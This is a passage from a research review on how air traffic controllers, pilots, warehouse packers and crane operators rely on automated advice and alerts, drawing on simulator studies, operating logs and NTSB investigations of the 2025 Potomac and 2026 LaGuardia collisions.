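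Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied controllers who shared the airspace with freely manoeuvring aircraft, for which they were no longer responsible. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than manually, but their performance on this main task fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. They also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. That seems a reasonable reaction to a poor aid, and in Lee and Moray's account it would make them more inclined to take over.

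However, Rovira and Parasuraman found no differences in trust ratings or in eye movements to the freely manoeuvring aircraft. Measuring only trust would have missed the damage to performance. The eye movements don't show whether controllers searched less for conflicts, because controllers weren't responsible for keeping those aircraft apart. Eye movements to the aircraft they were responsible for would be better evidence.

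In the same experiment, controllers did somewhat worse with an aid that tended to miss conflicts than with one that tended to give false alarms, but the difference was only a marginal trend. The direction is plausible, because a controller may need only a glance to dismiss a false alarm but will notice a missed conflict only if they are still checking for conflicts themselves. The trend is too weak to justify making alerts more sensitive.

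### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers also turn down advice that would have worked. According to Westin, poor acceptance has stopped several attempts to introduce advanced tools for detecting and resolving conflicts. This may be because the tools resolve conflicts differently from the controllers. An algorithm might always choose the shortest route, while a controller might prefer to turn two aircraft onto diverging courses even if that adds a few miles. Developers had tried to build controllers' rules of thumb into software, but couldn't guarantee that a proposal would match a particular controller's choice.

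In the European project MUFASA, Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst got around this by recording controllers' own solutions and later presenting them as a machine's advice. The sixteen participants, all from Shannon in Ireland, were twelve en-route controllers, three trainees near the end of their training and one tower controller. They averaged only 2.5 years' experience.

In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Each scenario had between 3 and 14 aircraft in a square sector 50 nautical miles wide, with one planned conflict between two of them. The controllers could change headings and speeds but not altitudes. After two weeks of preparation, the researchers brought the same controllers back to work with what they described as an automated aid. It proposed a new heading, a new speed or both, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject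 it.

Half of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| Proposal | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution (256) | 192 | 64 | 75.0% |
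| Colleague's solution (256) | 145 | 111 | 56.6% |

(TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page, puts the number of rejected own solutions at 61, which makes little difference.)

The controllers believed that all the advice came from the same machine. A general reluctance to take a machine's advice should therefore have affected both kinds of advice about equally, and can't by itself explain the gap of 18 percentage points. Most of that gap must come from the content of the advice. The comparison is fairly solid despite the small sample, because each controller received both kinds of advice and the statistical test treated the 16 controllers, rather than the 512 responses, as independent.

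Controllers could still have rejected some of the 64 solutions that were their own out of reluctance, or because they had changed their minds. Westin later analyzed how consistently controllers solved the same conflict by hand when they met it four times. They usually kept to the same broad plan, such as turning one aircraft behind the other, but varied the details, including whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A controller who turned an aircraft 20 degrees in the first week might prefer 30 degrees in the fourth, and would then reject the earlier solution for reasons unrelated to trust.

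Westin also tested whether the apparent source of advice mattered by giving five experienced controllers proposals attributed either to automation or to another controller. In questionnaires, the controllers slightly preferred the human adviser, but their responses in the simulator showed no such preference. They sometimes accepted proposals they disagreed with, which is another reason not to treat acceptance as a measure of trust. A sample of five is far too small to rule out a modest bias against automation.

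### Whether rejection means undertrust

Every proposal in the Shannon experiment would have solved its conflict, so all 175 rejections would count as underreliance in a two-by-two table of sound and unsound outputs. That label is probably wrong for many of them. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find their own preferred solutions. A controller who already has an equally good plan loses very little by rejecting the advice.

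Rejecting a proposal is an error only if the controller's own plan is worse, for example because it sends aircraft further off their routes or takes up attention needed elsewhere. Researchers can check this in a simulator by running the same traffic again with the rejected proposal in force and comparing the two outcomes.

The 75 percent figure is also a rough reference point. If controllers accept only three quarters of their own past solutions, a manager who sees 75 percent acceptance of a new tool shouldn't conclude that staff distrust it. The figure would differ with other traffic, and it would probably be higher if controllers could alter a proposal slightly before accepting it.

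Traffic level affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of proposals in the busier scenarios and 57.0 percent in the quieter ones. Westin suspects that under time pressure they decided before they had fully evaluated the advice. Several controllers said that in heavy traffic they felt driven by the display and cut short their own assessment. The experiment included no bad advice, so this did no harm, but it also didn't measure how many unsafe proposals controllers would have caught. With a tool that occasionally proposes a dangerous turn, acceptance might rise just when controllers have the least time to notice the danger.

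In half of the runs a proposal lapsed unless the controller accepted it, and in the other half the system carried it out unless the controller vetoed it within the 15 seconds. The researchers found no difference in reliance, although counting silence as consent might be expected to increase it. Controllers typically responded within five or six seconds, so the rule for silence rarely applied.

### A system that imitates or explains

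MAHALO, a later European project, used machine learning to generate the advice and varied how much the system explained. Westin and colleagues tested it with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and had usable data from 32. Controllers in Italy averaged 21 years of experience and those in Sweden 16.5, much more than the Shannon group. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that did routine work, such as clearing aircraft to climb, and proposed a heading when it detected a conflict.

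The proposals came from three kinds of model. A personal model matched the individual controller's usual solutions, and a group model matched those of the participants as a whole. An optimised model was designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest possible detour, regardless of the controllers' preferences. Controllers saw a line showing the proposed heading, either on its own, with a diagram of which headings and speeds would cause a conflict, or with both the diagram and a written explanation. The explanation included the distance at which the two aircraft would pass.

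Cocchioni (2023) describes conformance and transparency as independent, because a system can match a controller's style without explaining its solutions, and it can explain a solution the controller would not have chosen. Westin and colleagues expected explanations to help most when the system's solution differed from the controller's, since controllers need little explanation of their own plans.

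How closely the advice matched controllers' preferences affected their response to it, their agreement with it and how they resolved the conflicts. Passing distance was especially important for the optimised proposals. Controllers responded more favourably when the proposed distance was closer to the one they preferred. This does not necessarily reflect distrust. A model that minimises detours can let aircraft pass close to the required spacing, but a controller may want a few extra miles in case a pilot turns late. If the model does not account for late turns, the controller's preference may be the better judgement.

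Besides accepting a proposal, controllers in MAHALO could change the proposed heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. These options give a better measure of reliance than a yes-or-no choice because they separate a controller who rejects the whole plan from one who wants a slightly wider turn. However, only the Swedish version had a reject button, so the Italian controllers could not refuse a proposal and act on the other aircraft instead.

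The experiment provides less evidence about machine learning than its description suggests. Thirty-six conflicts per person were too few to train a personal model, so the researchers built the personal proposals from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. They did train the group models, using 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 for the Swedish trial. The results therefore show how controllers respond to personalised advice, but they do not show that software can learn a controller's style from a practical amount of data.

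The experiment also provides limited evidence about trust, although CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists trust among the things MAHALO set out to investigate. The seven measures in the main experiment covered acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, understanding, workload, response time and passing distance, but did not include a trust rating.

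In an earlier experiment by Westin, nine trainee controllers used two versions of a conflict diagram, one of which showed more about how the two aircraft's paths were related. The more informative version improved their understanding but did not lead them to accept more advice. It also did not change the effect of matching the advice to their style. The controllers used speed changes more often with this version, which suggests that a controller's style depends partly on the display. A system that had learned a controller's habits on one display might therefore no longer match them on another.

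Matching advice to a controller's style carries a risk for calibration. Westin warns that it can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well the system performs. It could also make the system less useful as a check on the controller. An agent that imitates a controller's plans will tend to repeat their flaws, and the controller will find the flawed plans familiar. An agent with a different method might be wrong just as often but in other cases, so a disagreement would at least prompt a second look. Imitation may still be a good way to introduce a tool, as Westin suggests.

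### Agents that run part of a sector

In MUFASA and MAHALO, controllers still decided what to do about each conflict. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) went further in its four-year LOKI project, developing a digital controller, DIRC, that carries out selected tasks on its own and coordinates with the human controller over who does what. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that in simulations, teams of human controllers and DIRC handled up to 25 percent more traffic than the maximum workload currently defined for a sector.

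This result measures only capacity, and it needs a comparison with human teams working the same traffic, for which Military Aerospace gives no figure. Sector limits may include a safety margin, so human controllers without DIRC might also manage 25 percent more for an hour. Military Aerospace also doesn't report how often controllers let a wrong action by DIRC stand, how long they took to notice one, or how well they took over its aircraft. The project examined how much automation aviation professionals consider appropriate and concluded that trust develops gradually, but trust can grow that way whether or not the agent deserves it.

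A controller's ability to take over matters more when an agent lets the team handle more aircraft. Suppose a sector's limit is 16 aircraft, and a controller and an agent together handle 20, with the controller directing 12 and the agent 8. If the agent stops working, the controller has 20 aircraft, 4 over the limit, and hasn't been giving instructions to 8 of them. The team could perform very well until then. To test whether controllers rely on such an agent appropriately, researchers would need to make it give wrong instructions in some runs and stop working at full load in others. They could then record how many wrong instructions the controllers stopped and whether the aircraft stayed separated.

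De Rooij (2025) opens a dissertation on cooperation between controllers and autonomous systems with psychologist Peter Hancock's warning that people who rarely have to respond will rarely do so when it matters. Claudatos examined a related problem in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, using data from eight retired controllers in a simulation with two levels of traffic and two levels of automated support for routine tasks. Conflict detection decreased, but the decrease was not statistically significant. With only eight people, a worrying decrease could easily fail to reach significance, so the study offers little reassurance.

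In Project Bluebird, the British air navigation provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are researching agents for air traffic control. Procter and Rouncefield, whose work is part of the project, say that the details of how such agents would be used remain unspecified. They consider two roles likely, and each calls for a different test. If the agent makes recommendations, researchers can use MUFASA's method with some unsafe proposals added. If the agent controls the sector and a person supervises it, researchers need to test whether that person notices errors and can take over.

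Procter and Rouncefield also want the agent's interface to support calibration in real time, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting. They cite warnings that supervisors may lose skills they no longer practise, and suggest rotating roles and keeping some hands-on control. A simulator study could test whether manual practice prevents this loss by having controllers take over from the agent before and after some months of mostly supervising, and comparing those who practised regularly with those who did not.

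### Cranes and yards

None of these experiments involved crane operators or yard supervisors, so the results may not carry over to them. MUFASA's findings seem most relevant to planning. A supervisor who assigns containers to slots often has several acceptable choices, just as a controller has several safe ways to separate two aircraft. Supervisors therefore probably reject some good plans because they prefer another. Researchers could check this by recording supervisors' own assignments and presenting them weeks later as the software's suggestions. Preference probably matters less when a crane operator sets a container down on a stack, because the corners have to line up.

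Metzger and Parasuraman's result could apply to a remote operator who watches several cranes and relies on an alarm to report faults. The cranes compete for the operator's attention, which is when complacency appears. An operator will usually notice a crane that stops, so it is more useful to simulate a failure in which the crane keeps working. For example, a lorry trailer might still be locked to the container as the crane lifts it, while the sensors show a normal load and only the camera picture shows the wheels leaving the ground.

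Taking over control is less dangerous in a yard if the machines stop safely when the software fails, but stopped cranes can delay the ship. A simulator study of crane operators should therefore measure delays as well as missed hazards. If it counted only missed hazards, an operator who stopped every crane at the slightest doubt would appear to rely on the machines perfectly.

### Small groups and short sessions

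Controllers' time is scarce. MAHALO researchers had three hours with each controller, which left room for only two traffic scenarios in the main experiment. Results from two conflict geometries may not hold for others. A practical way to get more data is to collect it during competence assurance, as Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015) did in *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*. They tracked controllers' eye movements to see how much attention they gave to two conflict detection tools.

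Small groups are a particular problem when a study tests a single surprise failure. If 15 of 16 controllers detected a conflict by hand and 10 of another 16 detected it when their aid failed, the detection rates would be 94 and 63 percent. Even if the aid made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time.

Controllers in a simulator also expect something to happen, much like volunteers in experiments with frequent failures. Each MAHALO run contained one conflict and one proposal, and a controller completed 18 runs in roughly 45 minutes of running traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman may therefore have found a smaller drop in detection than would follow months of correct alerts. But controllers new to an aid haven't learned where it tends to fail, so they may miss errors that an experienced user would anticipate. Their preferences may also change, and a controller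 who rejects a tool's unusual solutions in the first week might adopt them by the sixth month.

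## What operating records show

Records of normal work in control rooms, airliners and terminals cover conditions that simulations tend to leave out, such as experienced users, long quiet periods and agents that fail as often as they do in real use. The records show in detail what people did, but seldom whether the person or the machine was right.

### Matching alerts with responses

The log of a US air traffic control system shows when a conflict alert began, which aircraft it concerned and how close the software predicted they would come, but not what the controller did in response. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched alerts with recordings of radio and telephone calls to find this out. Analysts listened to the five minutes before and the five minutes after each alert.

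The recordings had gaps. Controllers who sit together may coordinate without using the telephone. No system records which pilot is on which frequency, and an alert can appear in one sector while the pilot is still talking to the previous sector's controller. One tape gained ten seconds an hour, which is enough to make an alert and a response appear in the wrong order.

The analysts matched 607 conflict alerts, mostly from the hours and sectors with the most alerts. Controllers made no recorded response to 62 percent of the alerts at en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, or to 44 percent of those at approach and tower facilities. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the hours studied led to an operational error, the Federal Aviation Administration's category for a controller letting aircraft get too close. When controllers did respond, they acted before the alert sounded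 for 67 percent of the aircraft involved.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate from this that as many as 87 percent of en-route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. They added the 62 percent that received no response to about two thirds of the remaining 38 percent, the share in which the controller had already acted. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper by the same team, again treated the 62 percent as unnecessary.

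This reasoning assumes that an alert was unnecessary if nobody responded and nothing went wrong. But these records don't distinguish a controller who correctly judged that the two aircraft would pass safely from one who never noticed the alert and was lucky. Some evidence suggests good judgement. About half of the aircraft in the en-route alerts had a special status, such as military flights in their own airspace, and controllers had often agreed the flight paths of these aircraft beforehand. The researchers still list failing to see or hear the alert as a possible reason for not responding.

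A recorded response is also weak evidence that the controller relied on the alert. Controllers gave instructions to 125 of the aircraft, but the analysts could clearly connect only 18 of those instructions to the conflict. The others could have been routine turns and climbs. Controllers whose first response after the alert was to tell a pilot about nearby traffic typically did so 78 seconds later, so they may have been following the situation rather than reacting to the alert.

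### Whether false alerts reduce responses

If most alerts are false, people may stop responding to the true ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. One reason to expect it is a study, cited by Allendoerfer and colleagues, in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of operating room alarms.

The most direct test in air traffic control is *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009). It used radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five US facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course or level, how long the change took and whether the aircraft lost the required separation. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation.

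Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert, which is probably the main reason the cry-wolf effect did not appear. A controller who finds conflicts by scanning the radar display will turn the aircraft whether the alert has been right 90% or 50% of the time. If this explanation is right, the result shows that controllers monitor traffic well, but it is weak evidence of how much they trust the alert.

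Controllers may also have been complying sensibly with an imperfect alert. When 47 percent of alerts are false, each alert still has about an even chance of being true, and the base-rate example showed that responding can be the better choice even when that chance is only 4.5 percent. The best response to a true alert might therefore be the same across the range of false-alert rates that controllers meet at work. Alternatively, controllers may forgive false alerts when they can see the cause on the display, which would fit the survey finding that they accept an alert once they understand its limits.

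The comparison could also have missed a real effect. With only five facilities, a correlation between false alerts and missed responses would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Facilities differ in traffic and staff, so one with many false alerts might have had unusually attentive controllers. If false alerts had dulled responses equally at all five, comparing them would not show it. The study is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect among these controllers but can't rule out a modest one.

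False alerts are sometimes much more common. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, 313 of which experts judged to be false. The paper warns that this can lead to a cry-wolf effect, in which controllers become desensitized to alerts. Desensitization seems most likely when nearly all alerts are false, but records like these, with only two true alerts, contain far too few to measure it.

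### Pilots and TCAS advisories

Compliance with TCAS advisories should be easier to score, because pilots are generally required to follow them and each calls for a definite vertical speed. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analyzed a year of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 initial advisories. They analyzed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds and could score all but 144, which only limited how fast the aircraft could climb or descend.

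Each pilot's response to an advisory was scored in two ways. The strict method follows IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, a guide for airlines analysing their own flight data. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory required. Under the lenient method, the pilot has five seconds to react and must then produce a normal acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A pilot who is changing vertical speed fast enough counts as following the advisory, even if the aircraft hasn't yet reached the required speed.

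| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

(The lenient figures add up the paper's breakdown for 1,029 advisories. The strict figures include three more.)

The large difference in opposite responses comes mostly from advisories to level off, which made up 65 percent of the total. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, roughly the average vertical speed in these cases, when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. If the pilots react after five seconds and slow the climb at the expected rate, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute at the eight-second mark and levels off a little over a second later. The strict method scores this correct response as opposite because the aircraft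 is still climbing at eight seconds.

Some crews did respond late, though. In one example, the aircraft complied more than 20 seconds after the advisory. Among advisories to stop climbing that lasted at least 12 seconds, 22 percent of responses still counted as opposite under the strict method after 12 seconds. By then, a pilot who reacted on time could have stopped a climb of more than 3,000 feet per minute. The lenient method can hide such delays because it counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction. An aircraft that keeps climbing only slightly more slowly therefore counts as a weak response.

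By both methods, pilots often handled climb and descend advisories badly. Even by the lenient method, they followed only 30 percent of the climb advisories and 34 percent of the descend advisories. More time did not help much. Of the 22 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds and whose advisory was still active after twelve, 20 had still not responded and the other 2 were changing speed the wrong way.

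Published summaries of compliance can sound quite different. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's going on up there?*, report the strict result, that pilots flew 58 percent of advisories in the opposite direction or did not follow them. Airbus, citing a EUROCONTROL study, says more than 40 percent of advisories were not followed correctly, which is close to the lenient result.

A pilot who trusts TCAS completely may still react late because the advisory is startling, or pull up too gently from lack of practice. The data work out to about one advisory per 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might get one every nine years. That is too rare for pilots to learn from experience how reliable the advisories are or to become good at following them. By the lenient method, airline crews followed 59 percent of advisories and business-jet crews 40 percent, but the study did not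 examine why.

One common explanation, that pilots see the other aircraft and decide they don't need to manoeuvre, can't account for most of the problem. This should happen mostly at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, but even above 29,000 feet only 14 percent of climb advisories counted as followed under the strict method.

The effect on safety is also hard to establish. Michalski and Drozdowski compared the vertical separation between aircraft at their closest point, using encounters in which they came within one nautical mile and 1,000 feet of each other. By the strict method, the average separation after descend advisories was 407 feet when pilots followed them (4 cases) and 295 feet when the response was too weak (12 cases). For climb advisories, the comparison included only one case in which the pilot followed the advisory.

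For advisories to stop climbing, the pattern was reversed, and the "opposite" responses had the largest average separation, 872 feet. TCAS typically issues these advisories when two aircraft approach adjacent levels quickly, even though each crew intends to stop 1,000 feet from the other. If both level off as planned, they will be about 1,000 feet apart however slowly the pilots respond to TCAS. The larger separation doesn't show that ignoring the advisory was appropriate, because the pilots can't be sure that the other aircraft will level off. Scoring reliance would also require estimating how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS, which the study did not attempt. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the study is "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses degrade safety.

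Compliance figures also leave out aircraft whose TCAS gives no advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski found that some aircraft flew in the same airspace with TCAS out of service or set to show only traffic warnings. Crews on those flights receive no advisory to disobey, so response logs don't record what may be the most complete form of disuse.

### Overrides in warehouses

In warehouses, researchers can sometimes change the advice at random and see how overrides change. Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem (2022) did this with Alibaba in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. Software told packers which box to use for an order and how to arrange the items in it. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and packing took longer when they did.

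Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such departures. Sometimes workers know something the software doesn't and have a better solution. At other times the instructions are too complex to carry out exactly, or the worker would rather not try. A log that records only "larger box used" doesn't show which reason applied. The difference matters because better data about the items would help with the first, and simpler packing plans with the second.

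The researchers built an algorithm that predicted when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instruction in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 29.5 percent under the old algorithm, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

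Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the aviation records, but it only shows the effect of changing the advice. Overrides fell because the software proposed boxes that workers were more willing to use, much as the controllers in Westin's study were more likely to accept advice that matched their own solutions. This could have happened without workers trusting the software more or getting better at spotting its mistakes.

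The shorter packing time suggests that many of the old overrides reflected a poor instruction. But to judge a single override, someone would have to try the items in the smaller box, which doesn't happen when a worker takes a larger one straight away.

### Interventions and staffing at automated terminals

At an automated terminal, the nearest thing to an override rate is the share of crane lifts in which a remote operator takes over. This rate counts both lifts in which the crane stops and signals for help, leaving the operator no choice about relying on it, and lifts in which the operator steps in while the crane is working normally. Two terminals could both report interventions in 50 of 1,000 lifts, with 45 requested by the crane at the first and 5 at the second. Their rates would be equal, but the first would mostly reflect how often cranes needed help, and the second how often operators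 chose to step in.

The number of cranes per operator is just as ambiguous. Suppose an operator looks after six cranes that each make 20 lifts an hour. If 5 percent of lifts need three minutes of help each, the operator is busy for 18 minutes an hour. Watching the last 20 seconds of all 120 lifts as well brings that to 58 minutes. A second operator with the same number of cranes never watches a normal lift, but 15 percent of lifts need help, which takes 54 minutes. Both operators would look fully occupied to a manager, who might give each of them fewer cranes. Better calibration might free most of the first operator's time, provided the checks aren't catching real errors, but only better cranes would free the second's.

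Productivity, usually counted in crane moves per hour, is no better a measure of reliance. It depends on the ship, the yard layout and the supply of tractors as well as on the operators. Operators who let every lift run would also raise the count until a bad lift damaged something.

Driverless tractors have less of an operating record. The trial at the Port of Tyne, in north-east England, did not test the conditions of a busy yard, where many of them would work among people. Two driverless tractors may each stop for the other and block a lane. Lorry drivers who learn that the tractors always give way may begin to cut in front of them. A supervisor who can watch one vehicle closely has to rely on alarms when there are ten. These are problems of reliance that can't be predicted by scaling up results from one vehicle in a controlled trial.

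A small trial also can't show that serious failures are rare. If a tractor completed 300 journeys without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 journeys, with 95 percent confidence. The record is even harder to interpret if someone on board or nearby was ready to stop the tractor, since some journeys may have ended safely only because that person stepped in. The trial log would need to include each intervention and what the tractor was about to do.

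### What a log would need to score reliance

A log should record what the agent proposed, whether the proposal was on the person's screen, what the person did and who started any intervention. For a sample of cases, it should also record what the person planned to do before seeing the proposal. To assess warnings, analysts also need records of dangerous events for which no alert sounded. Radar tracks can supply these in air traffic control, and damage reports and camera recordings can supply some of them in a yard.

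The most important addition is an independent judgement of whether outputs were sound. A random sample is enough, as long as it includes both accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose a yard's supervisors accept 9,000 of 10,000 proposed container moves and reject 1,000. Reviewers who don't know what the supervisors decided examine 200 moves from each group. They find 4 unsound moves in the accepted sample and 120 in the rejected sample.

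Scaled up, that means the supervisors accepted about 180 unsound moves and rejected 600, and accepted 8,820 sound moves and rejected 400. They therefore accepted about 96 percent of the sound moves and 23 percent of the unsound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.4.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the four errors found among the accepted moves. The true number of such errors could plausibly be from about 50 to 450, which would put the share of unsound moves that people accepted between roughly 8 and 43 percent. Yards and control rooms tend to review overrides and incidents because those stand out, but reviewers would learn more about overreliance by spending most of their time on accepted proposals that drew no complaints.

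## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators can often establish what an operations log leaves out. They interview the people involved, match voice recordings to radar tracks, and simulate what other equipment would have done. But they look for causes and ways to prevent a repeat, and don't measure anyone's trust. Reading an accident as a failure of trust or reliance therefore goes beyond the official causes and needs its own evidence.

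### Reagan National, 2025: an alert 26 seconds before the collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the sequence of events to the second.

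One controller was handling the airport's arrivals and departures as well as the helicopters passing through. To make room for departures, he asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took them across the helicopter's route along the river. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet, then 6.5 nautical miles away. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had it in sight, and the controller approved his request for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by watching it.

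| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert starts in the tower while the controller is busy with another helicopter |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the jet in sight; at about this time the jet's TCAS announces "Traffic. Traffic." |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch and blocks most of the instruction |
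| 15 | The instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation again; the controller approves |
| 7 | The conflict alert stops |
| 6 | The instructor tells the pilot to move left |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull up |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet, and the alert starts again |

Controllers in this tower heard conflict alerts often. The tone is audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last half hour, and display recordings for the last 18 minutes show five separate alerts. Controllers told investigators that the alert often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or kept sounding after they had dealt with the problem. Three algorithms can trigger the alert, but the sound and the flashing letters are the same for all three, so controllers must judge for themselves how serious each conflict is.

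There is only weak evidence that false alerts had taught the controller to ignore a true one. He called the helicopter six seconds after the alert began, and he spent part of that time finishing another conversation. The Board's analysis, which its chair presented to a congressional committee (Homendy, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*), cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. The controller also recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted him. Wilson's (2026) presentation to the Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, lists desensitization only as a concern.

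The controller's wording was a bigger problem than his timing. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules call for a safety alert that gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend "immediately". He instead asked a question, then gave an instruction that the crew mostly didn't hear. The Board concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision. It thinks he asked the question because that took less mental effort than composing a full alert when he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies.

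A controller can respond promptly to a valid alert and still respond badly. The Board asked the FAA to make the alert reflect the severity of the conflict and to train controllers to use the new version. An FAA manager testified that existing software could use different colours or sounds for the three algorithms. Graded alerts would help controllers judge each conflict, much like the updating confidence display that McGuirl and Sarter tested on pilots.

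### What else people relied on that night

The best-supported case of overtrust in the Board's analysis was the controller's trust in the helicopter's instructor pilot. The controller expected the helicopter to stay clear of the jet because the instructor had said he could see it. According to Homendy, the instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Several airplanes were approaching in the dark, each visible only as a point of light. Poor radio reception had kept the crew from hearing the word "circling", which would have hinted at the jet's path. The instructor also replied almost at once, which suggests he answered out of habit. Another Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had found it, if he knew it was far away.

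Repeated safe crossings gave controllers who judged by results good reason to trust these reports, although most crossings would probably have ended safely even if the helicopter crew had never found the airplane. A controller who counted those crossings as successes for visual separation was learning from events that hadn't tested it. In trust models that add up successes and failures, such experience would raise trust without making it more accurate.

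The helicopter crew also relied on an instrument that was probably wrong. Small permitted errors in the altimeter system add up, and the Board concluded that the crew likely saw an altitude about 100 feet below the true one, so they would have believed they were under the route's 200-foot limit when they weren't. Pilots could not have found this error by checking the altimeter on the ground, because part of it arises only when the rotor is turning. Of 523 helicopter flights along that part of the route, 260 exceeded the limit at some point.

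Both helicopter pilots had tablets that could show nearby traffic. In a simulation, the tablet software gave a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but the tablets weren't connected to the pilots' helmets, and nobody could have heard the warning over the noise. Other pilots in the unit said that low-level flying was too demanding for them to watch the screen. This is disuse of a helpful tool, but it doesn't show whether the pilots distrusted it.

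The jet's TCAS did not issue an advisory to climb. It worked as intended, because its designers had suppressed such advisories below 900 feet during descent to avoid nuisance alerts. The crew got only the announcement of traffic, and their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on that alone. It had also trained them to follow a full advisory even against a controller's instruction, and the Board thinks they would probably have done so. In simulations of a newer system, allowing advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent.

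The announcement "Traffic. Traffic." doesn't include the other aircraft's position. The Board simulated a system that gives the other aircraft's direction, height and distance. It would have warned the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. The announcement they received came about 20 seconds before.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists among the causes that the FAA placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and the available data, and failed to act on earlier recommendations. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The second cause listed is the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, which is a procedure, not a machine. The Board then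 lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's workload and missing safety alerts, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter errors. It also cites the limits of the collision warning equipment as a contributing factor.

### LaGuardia, 2026: an alert that never came

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and AVweb's *NTSB Prelim* reports that 39 people were injured. The controller had cleared the truck to cross when the jet was already down to about 100 feet, according to Wilder (2026), in *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision*. One controller was working both the ground and runway frequencies while the airport dealt with another emergency.

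LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, tracks aircraft and vehicles and is supposed to warn the tower of possible collisions, but it gave no warning. The fire trucks had no transponders, which report a vehicle's identity and position, so the system couldn't track them reliably. According to the trade site FOD News, federal regulators had pointed out this gap a year earlier.

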